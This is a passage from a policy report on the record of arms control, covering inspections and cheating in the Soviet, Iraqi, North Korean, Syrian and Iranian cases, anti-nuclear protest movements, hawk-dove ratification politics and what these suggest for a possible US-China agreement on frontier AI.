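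Defenders of competition also cite INF as evidence that an arms build-up can lead to a treaty. Reagan proposed banning these missiles in 1981, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1983 the United States began to station its own in Western Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes. The Soviets accepted the ban four years later. The build-up probably helped produce the treaty, since the United States would have had little to offer without missiles to trade, but it was not enough by itself. The Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks. They negotiated seriously only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, while the freeze campaign and other protests were pressing Western leaders to negotiate.

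*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is a statistical study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections of their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) promise to pursue disarmament.

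Countries that don't want the bomb are more likely to join the treaty, so simply comparing members with non-members would prove little. To correct for this, Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to bind itself. They then compared members and non-members that were similar in this willingness and in other ways, such as the threats they faced. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year.

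This is better evidence than a count of who kept their promises, but it has limits. A country's record on other treaties is only a rough guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb, because a government could join treaties on trade and human rights but treat its own weapons differently. On most counts, fewer than 20 countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a few disputed cases could change the result. Nearly every country has now joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The study also cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of American and Soviet pressure on their allies. Finally, it concerns countries that agreed not to acquire a weapon they did not yet have, under a treaty that let the strongest powers keep theirs, whereas a limit on frontier AI between the United States and China would have to restrain the countries that lead in the technology.

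### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Since New START expired, no treaty has limited the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States did not reply, according to the Arms Control Association. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant says the two countries have not had even an unofficial understanding since the treaty ended.

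Some older agreements survive. American and Russian officials still notify each other of missile launches, for instance, and both countries run centres that exchange urgent messages around the clock. These measures reduce the danger of a mistake but don't limit either country's weapons.

The NPT is still in force, but its members can't agree on what to do next. A four-week review conference in New York ended on 22 May without a final document, the third review conference in a row to fail. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. In AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails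 to reach agreement* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, says that the treaty's foundations are "cracking" because of the major powers.

Observers disagree about how much the failure means. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional dispute, and thinks future ones should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. The drafts support that complaint, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the first version included calls for a successor to New START and criticism of growing arsenals, but the last omitted both. Members' legal duties remain the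 same with or without a final document. The next review is due in 2031.

Six months later, on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin issued their joint declaration in Shenzhen. In its one point on nuclear weapons, as published by Xinhua, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. The text sets no limits or timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

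China has long refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published statement did not repeat this condition, though it may still apply. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, and China broke them off over American arms sales to Taiwan.

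*From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, suggests first steps for the United States, Russia and China. All three could warn one another before launching missiles, as Russia already does with each of the other two, and China could set up a crisis centre like the American and Russian ones. More ambitiously, they could promise to stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might agree because it would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. Downs and colleagues would call such a promise shallow, but it would still limit the United States and Russia. ECFR warns, though, that a limit without formal verification could become unstable.

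Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that treaties built for two superpowers can be adapted for three. It sees more promise in agreements about the use of AI in nuclear forces, because concern about military AI and AI safety has already given cooperation between countries new momentum. Governments have fairly readily rejected the idea of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon by itself, but they have not yet formally committed to ruling it out. The first draft at the NPT review conference mentioned keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but the phrase had been removed by the fourth draft.

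## Secret violations, false accusations and abandoned agreements

While American inspectors were living beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was running a large biological weapons programme that it had promised not to have. Unlike the missile treaty, the ban on biological weapons had no inspectors. But inspection alone has not always been enough to save an agreement, as North Korea and Iran show.

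### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final wording with the United States, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but they may do research for medicine and protection.

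The negotiators gave the convention no inspectors and no organisation to run it. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. American officials accepted these weak terms partly because they saw little military use for biological weapons and had already decided to do without them.

At about the time Washington ended its biological weapons programme, Moscow set up a large new one based on recent advances in biotechnology (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Five military facilities took part, along with nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The West learned the full size of the programme only when senior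 scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, raises the possibility that American deception fed this suspicion. If so, the lack of inspections harmed both sides, because the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

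In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat from illegal market stalls. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* says the authorities culled more than 100 stray dogs and other animals and refused to let independent scientists investigate. News of the accident reached the West that autumn and stunned intelligence analysts, who had completely missed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the United States still did not make the formal complaint that the Biological Weapons Convention allows.

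American officials publicly accused the Soviet Union, but not every scientist believed them. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk reported nothing unusual, which increased the doubts of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. Others pointed out that the anthrax could have come from defensive research, which is legal. The National Security Archive, which published declassified papers on the case, traces much of the dispute to different standards of proof. An intelligence agency may have to act on what is probable, before it can rule out other explanations as a scientist would want to.

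In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, admitted that the military had caused the deaths. He had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979. Meselson then took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory. If inspectors had had the right to visit in 1979, they might have settled the matter then.

Even after the first defection, American and British leaders protested to Gorbachev only in private, because they wanted his reforms to succeed. In September 1992 Yeltsin's government promised to end the programme and allow visits. Western experts never got into the military facilities, and the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about them in 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*. Russia now denies having such a programme, but the American government maintains that Russia has one.

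Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union kept the missile treaty that had inspectors while violating the ban on biological weapons, which had none. This suggests that a government's honesty can depend less on who leads it than on whether anyone can check its compliance. The comparison is imperfect because a biological weapons programme is also much easier to hide than a missile force. A vaccine factory can look very much like a weapons factory, so inspectors might not have recognised what they saw.

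In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would expose trade secrets and biodefence research without catching a determined cheater. Supporters replied that even an imperfect system would make cheating riskier, and that a cover story like the one about bad meat is harder to maintain when foreign inspectors are on site. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has been able to test them because the convention still has no inspectors.

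### The sites Iraq did not declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections that the NPT requires. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, during the 1980s and found the declared uranium where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to build a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. According to the Washington Institute, inspectors found nuclear activity at 30 sites after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had declared only one of them.

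The inspectors had done the job that governments gave them. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some states insisted that the agency should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions", and many were uneasy about its using information from other countries' satellites and spies. Newspapers had speculated for years about a secret Iraqi programme, but the agency had no hard information, according to an IAEA account. A clean inspection report was therefore accurate about the uranium Iraq had declared, but badly misleading as a guide to whether Iraq had a secret programme.

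After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but Iraq tried to hide its programme from them. Iraqi officials removed uranium-enrichment equipment from two sites and kept inspectors away from the places where they had hidden it. In June 1991, guards at Falluja fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. FAS, drawing on the agency's 1997 report, records that Iraq issued a fuller declaration on 7 July but kept lying about the purpose of Al Atheer, its centre for developing the weapon itself.

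South Africa, by contrast, announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons, and it invited the IAEA to every site connected with the old programme. It had secretly dismantled all seven of its devices by 1991, according to an analysis by a participant in the inspections (SIPRI, 2023). A government that has really stopped can do a lot to convince others, although this is easier if it doesn't expect an invasion.

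Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, won several reforms in 1991 and 1992. The agency's board confirmed that he could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. Governments also had to submit the design of a new nuclear plant when they decided to build it. Previously, they could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The larger change was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced on 15 May 1997. A country that accepts it must report on its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. In a country with both kinds of agreement, the IAEA can draw conclusions about whether undeclared material exists, as well as whether declared material is missing.

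More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung points out. A government with something to hide can decline it without breaking any rule, though declining may raise suspicion.

### A false declaration in North Korea

The inspectors were much more suspicious when they reached North Korea in May 1992. The government showed them less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, in a single operation in 1990. According to the United Nations, the IAEA's analyses pointed to several operations instead.

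Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves waste, and the plutonium and waste from one operation should match, but in North Korea they did not. The mismatch indicated that the government had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The IAEA admitted that it could not tell from its analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to the kilograms needed for a bomb.

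American satellites had photographed two places that might hold the waste, and the agency wanted to visit them. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection, using the power his board had confirmed after Iraq. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. In a paper it later circulated to the treaty's members, North Korea (1995) called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff.

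In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from setting aside the rods they needed to work out how much plutonium it had made. Blix warned that the chance to do so would be "lost within days", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

President Bill Clinton's administration considered bombing the reactor but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would kill a huge number of people in Seoul. China opposed economic sanctions. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea made a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, with inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

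The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to the bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea disabled the monitoring equipment, as an IAEA report recorded, and expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors returned for a time but have had no access since April 2009, according to a 2022 IAEA report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

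Opponents of the deal are right that North Korea took the oil and cheated, and defenders are right that it separated no plutonium at the frozen plant for eight years and that the United States was far behind schedule with the reactors. Inspectors exposed the false declaration within months, so neither account points to a failure of detection. The formula for lasting restraint depends on a cheater losing the benefits once the other side finds out, but nobody was prepared to impose a heavy enough loss on North Korea because it could threaten Seoul.

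### Syria after 2013

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then helped arrange a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up his chemical arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and contractors abroad had destroyed the declared stockpile by early 2016.

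The attacks continued. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. They also blamed it for several attacks with chlorine, which Syria could legally own for ordinary uses but not use as a weapon. Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

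Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in late 2017. The OPCW's members voted the next year to let the organisation name culprits itself, and it later blamed the Syrian government for an attack at Douma that killed 43 people in April 2018. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures did Assad little harm compared with what he stood to lose in the war.

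The 2013 deal kept Assad's forces from using the 1,300 tonnes that inspectors saw removed, and it may have kept some of it from other armed groups. But destroying what a government declares does not necessarily disarm it. Inspectors had no offer of real help until a new government came to power after Assad fell in December 2024, and the OPCW has estimated that they may have more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

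### The weapons Iraq did not have

In 2003 the American and British governments made the opposite mistake. UN inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. For the next four years, the IAEA could only check once a year on the uranium still under its seals, according to its own account, published by the Acronym Institute.

US and British leaders were certain about what Iraq had done in the meantime. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The next month, the British government claimed in a dossier that Iraq could have some of them ready within 45 minutes. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that he was presenting facts based on solid intelligence.

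Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had made more than 700 visits to about 400 sites without finding significant stocks of banned weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix, who now led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was more guarded. In January he complained that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament, and in March he asked for some more months of inspections. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

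The Iraq Survey Group, which the American-led coalition set up to find the weapons, published its main report in October 2004. It concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks, apart from some old munitions. It also found that Saddam had wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. His intentions were therefore close to what his accusers believed, but the weapons they had cited to justify the war did not exist.

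The official British inquiry into the Iraq war, led by John Chilcot, found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified", though many critics of the war still believe that leaders lied. Intelligence analysts remembered how thoroughly Iraq had fooled inspectors before 1991. Once they assumed that Saddam Hussein was good at hiding weapons, they could treat an empty building as further evidence that he was hiding them.

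Iraq let inspectors in only when American troops were gathering nearby, so President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair could fairly claim credit for the inspections. Blix and ElBaradei never declared Iraq free of weapons, but their inspections were producing better information than American and British intelligence agencies were, and Bush and Blair didn't wait for the results.

### The agreement with Iran

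Iran had a poor record of compliance when it reached a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in July 2015. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in 2005, and Iran had ignored most of the demands the Security Council made between 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The new deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, therefore relied heavily on verification.

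Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of 3.67%, which is suitable for power stations but well below the roughly 90% needed for weapons. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. American officials calculated that Iran would now need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. That would give inspectors time to notice and governments time to react.

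In March 2018 Yukiya Amano, then director general of the IAEA, told its board that Iran was keeping its commitments and that inspectors had been able to visit every place they needed to see. Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May. The next day Amano repeated that Iran was complying and called the inspections there "the world's most robust nuclear verification regime", as UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) reported.

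Trump left the deal because he objected that its main limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, not because inspectors had caught Iran breaking it. Israel had also just published documents from an archive in Tehran indicating that Iran had lied about its past work on weapons. A critic could accept all of Amano's findings and still consider the deal a bad one, but after Trump left, the limits ended much sooner than they would have under the deal.

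Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while European governments tried, with little success, to offset the renewed American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%. By June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms at that level, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

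On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed in September on how inspections could resume, and cancelled that arrangement in November after a new demand from the board. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran.

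Before June 2025 inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. Since then they have inspected the Bushehr power station, but Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. They also do not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran declared. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite photographs of the entrance to a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from the photographs what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran refused to let inspectors visit.

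In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China among those against. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) notes that further sanctions are unlikely because both countries have a veto. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were, or where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium were. Trump had suggested the day before that he needed no deal with Iran, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

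Iran argues that inspections now endanger it. Attacks followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, and Iran says the US State Department's offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear programme could turn inspectors into spies. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

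The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Their statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), published by the UK government, adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Iran could be hiding a bomb programme, or hiding its uranium to protect it from air strikes. Coe and Vaynman found the same ambiguity in Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors.

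Defenders can point out that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which inspectors could not have done. How far the attacks set Iran back is uncertain, partly because nobody can now inspect the plants.

Trump could leave the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran by himself because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. Senate approval would not have guaranteed its survival, since presidents also withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved. Governments can partly protect themselves by exchanging concessions in small steps, so neither has given up much if the other withdraws.

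### Where each agreement failed

| Case | Could inspectors enter? | Did anyone find the breach? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Only fully after defections in 1989 and 1992 | Private protests, then a Russian promise of visits |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared sites only | Not until Iraq had lost a war | Yes, with inspections across the country |
| North Korea, 1992 | Yes, but not at two suspected waste sites | Yes, within months | Partly, with an eight-year freeze |
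| Syria after 2013 | Yes, with obstruction | Yes | Two rounds of missile strikes and loss of its vote |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Yes | Inspectors found no significant stocks | The United States and Britain invaded anyway |
| Iran, 2016–18 | Yes | Inspectors reported compliance | The United States left |
| Iran since 2019 | Less from 2021, hardly at all since June 2025 | Yes, though much is now unknown | Renewed sanctions and two bombing campaigns |

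Better inspection could have helped most in the Soviet case and in Iraq before 1991, where violations went undetected for years. It would have done much less in North Korea or Syria, where investigators found enough evidence but other governments were unwilling to fight a large war over it or could not overcome a veto. A lack of information was also not the main problem when Bush and Blair went to war or when Trump left the Iran agreement, since the inspectors had done their work and the leaders acted regardless.

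The table lists cases because they went wrong, so people who distrust leaders can find support in every row. Most members of the NPT have never tried to build a bomb, and inspections that find no violations rarely make the news. The table is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out violations that nobody has discovered. A similar list drawn up in 1978 would have omitted the Soviet biological programme.

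## Whether public opinion changes what leaders do

Frightened or angry voters might have stopped Bush and Blair from invading Iraq or Trump from leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, although better inspection would not have. Campaigners against nuclear weapons tried twice during the Cold War to force leaders to show restraint. A treaty followed each time, and historians still argue about how much credit the campaigners deserve.

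### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States, the chemist Linus Pauling gathered the signatures of over 9,000 scientists, and researchers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a product of the explosions that the body absorbs like calcium. By 1957 nearly two-thirds of Americans polled by Gallup supported stopping hydrogen bomb tests if other countries did the same.

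The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in late 1958 and began to negotiate a permanent ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The talks had stalled over underground explosions, which instruments abroad could not always tell from earthquakes. In early 1963 President John F. Kennedy wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. That summer the three governments left underground tests out of the treaty and banned all the others, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

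Lawrence Wittner, who wrote *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history of the movement, believes that protest was essential to both the pause and the treaty. Some of his better evidence comes from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who mainly credited Pauling and two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace, rather than officials, with persuading the president.

Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened him and Khrushchev in October 1962, and Kennedy hoped a ban would slow China's work on a bomb. He also worked to win public support rather than simply following public opinion. When the treaty reached the Senate, letters to Congress were about 15 to 1 against it. Kennedy helped organise a citizens' committee to campaign for it, and by the time of the vote around 80% of Americans were in favour.

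The protesters' influence shows most clearly in what the treaty covered. They had made people afraid of fallout, and the treaty stopped nearly all of it. But it did not slow the arms race, and the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests, all underground. With the fallout nearly gone, the movement lost most of its supporters.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72% of Americans supported a freeze. On 12 June about a million people demonstrated for it in New York, and that autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a vote.

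Congress was less enthusiastic. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202, then passed a weaker one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Senate voted it down that October, 58 to 40. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

The campaign did not achieve what it demanded. But Reagan, who had been in no hurry to negotiate when he took office, announced in May 1982 that he wanted talks on deep cuts in long-range missiles, and they opened the next month. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interest Americans and Soviets shared in avoiding war. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987.

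The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped bring Reagan into arms talks with the Soviet Union. Soviet behaviour had not improved by the spring of 1982, but the freeze was quickly gaining support in town meetings and Congress. Protest also gave moderate members of Congress leverage. In 1983 several Democrats voted for the MX, a new American missile, in return for a more flexible American position in the talks. Wittner cites Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that the White House had seen the movement as a serious threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's chances in the 1984 election. Wittner also argues that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev.

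Others credit the American military build-up, Gorbachev or Reagan himself. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he was shaken in late 1983 by reports that Soviet leaders really feared an American attack. Protests also failed to stop new American missiles from arriving in Western Europe that November. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer dates Reagan's change of course to his speech of January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. If she is right, Reagan softened before Gorbachev could have influenced him, though Gorbachev can still explain why the talks succeeded. The freeze campaign does not fully explain the change either, since the Senate had just rejected its proposal, although Reagan did face an election in 1984.

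The evidence that protest had an effect is strongest for the start of the talks and weakest for their outcome. A president can open negotiations to satisfy worried voters, but a treaty requires the other government's agreement. Public support for the freeze was also conditional, since most people in the same 1982 poll opposed it when told that the Soviets could cheat without detection.

### Why hawks have an easier time

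In a democracy, a president who wants to limit weapons also has to convince legislators that the other side will comply. The saying that only Nixon could go to China means that a leader known for toughness can make peace with an enemy more easily than one known for wanting peace. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) explain why in *The Ratification Premium*, using a formal model and four American treaties.

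In the model, the president knows whether the rival can be trusted, but the senator whose vote decides the matter does not. Everyone would like to spend less on weapons, and everyone would also like a larger share of whatever the two countries are competing for. If the home country devotes a share *m* of its resources to its military and the rival a share *r*, a politician's payoff is:

**(1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)**

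The number *g* measures how much the politician cares about the competition, so it is high for a hawk and low for a dove. Suppose a treaty would cut *m* from 15% to 14% and *r* from 10% to 5%. A rival that cheats stays at 10%.

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk (g = 0.9)** | 1.390 | 1.523 | 1.385 |
| **Dove (g = 0.4)** | 1.090 | 1.155 | 1.093 |

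A hawkish leader gains from an arms treaty only if the rival complies, so a senator can take that leader's signature as a sign that the deal is safe. A dovish leader's signature gives the senator no such evidence, because a dove would like to spend less on arms even without a treaty and so gains whether or not the rival complies.

A dovish president can get round this by winning the support of a well-informed hawk in the Senate, usually by promising to spend more on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the ratification premium. Jimmy Carter, who had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, needed Senator Sam Nunn's help with SALT II, the successor to the 1972 missile agreement. Nunn and two colleagues asked for the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5% a year instead of the 3% Carter had requested. On 12 December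 1979 Carter announced growth of about 4%. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on the treaty.

Barack Obama conceded even more to get New START through the Senate. He promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise the American nuclear arsenal and still won only 71 votes to 26, with the support of fewer than a third of Republican senators. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty also cut long-range warheads. It had no inspection system of its own, and Senator John Kerry called it flimsy, but the Senate approved it with no votes against.

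The comparison is suggestive, but the treaties differed in more than the president's party. Russia had invaded Georgia before New START came to a vote, and the new inspection rules gave senators more to argue about. Nunn is also an awkward example. Colleagues trusted him on defence, but his voting record puts him slightly to the left of the senator whose vote Carter needed.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, looked for the same advantage among ordinary Americans. In survey experiments, they randomly assigned people to read about either a hawkish or a dovish leader who makes an offer to an enemy. People judged the offer more favourably when it came from a hawk. They had more confidence in the policy and were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate, and the advantage held whether or not the offer succeeded.

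Hawks may not have this advantage abroad. In a later article, *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022), Mattes and Weeks argue that hawks who make peace offers may have trouble convincing the other country, which has good reason to doubt them. Beijing, for example, may suspect a trap when an offer comes from a leader tough enough to reassure American senators.

Trump's long hostility towards China should therefore make it easier for him to sell an AI agreement at home than it would be for a Democrat. A Democratic successor might have to win support by spending more on military AI, which would undo some of the restraint. Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to increase the concessions needed to win support, and to tempt presidents into agreements that need no Senate vote. Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI is an agreement of this kind.

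### Taking the rival's point of view

A natural remedy for the security dilemma is to ask people to imagine how their country looks to the other side. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), a survey experiment run in parallel in China and the United States. Some respondents had to consider a dispute from the other country's position before choosing a policy.

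Thinking about a rival's position changed people's choices, but often towards escalation. Someone who does this may conclude that the rival is scared and needs reassurance, or that it is determined and needs to be stopped. Both the American and Chinese publics reasoned in the way that drives the security dilemma, the Chinese more than the Americans.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, used data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and found the opposite, that taking the other side's perspective reduces the wish to escalate. It also found that nationalism consistently went with hawkish views. The studies may disagree because they model the answers differently, and until other researchers settle the question, empathy can't be relied on to calm either public. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for the American military, also warns that trying to take a competitor's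 perspective can make a conflict worse.

Facts that should reassure the public do not seem to work much better. Bell and Quek reminded respondents of trade between the two countries, their nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms, which Jervis stressed. Theorists expect these things to ease a security dilemma, but the reminders did little to reduce respondents' sense of threat.

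Leaders may do better in a compromise if they let their own people feel that they have won. During the trade war between the United States and China, Quek and a colleague tested ways of describing a compromise to Chinese citizens. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, some descriptions made backing down less politically damaging for the Chinese government. But when the American government claimed victory in the same words, it could undermine this effect, even if the Americans were the ones backing down. If two presidents each claim victory after a summit on AI, each may make it harder for the other to keep the agreement.

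Very little of this research concerns AI. One of the closest studies, a 2016 experiment by Michael Horowitz, found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Researchers published many polls about AI from 2024 to 2026, but few, if any, experiments testing whether inspections change support for an AI treaty or whether talk of a race changes support for a slowdown. For now, the expectation that verification would win over sceptics about AI rests mainly on polls about nuclear weapons from the 1980s.

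### From survey answers to treaties

An experiment on an imaginary treaty measures people's first reactions, before senators or companies have campaigned against the treaty. Kertzer and other political scientists found no sign that the imaginary setting itself distorts the answers, but they did find that adding detail to a scenario weakens the effect of whatever the researchers are testing. Real treaty debates are full of detail, so effects outside the laboratory are probably smaller.

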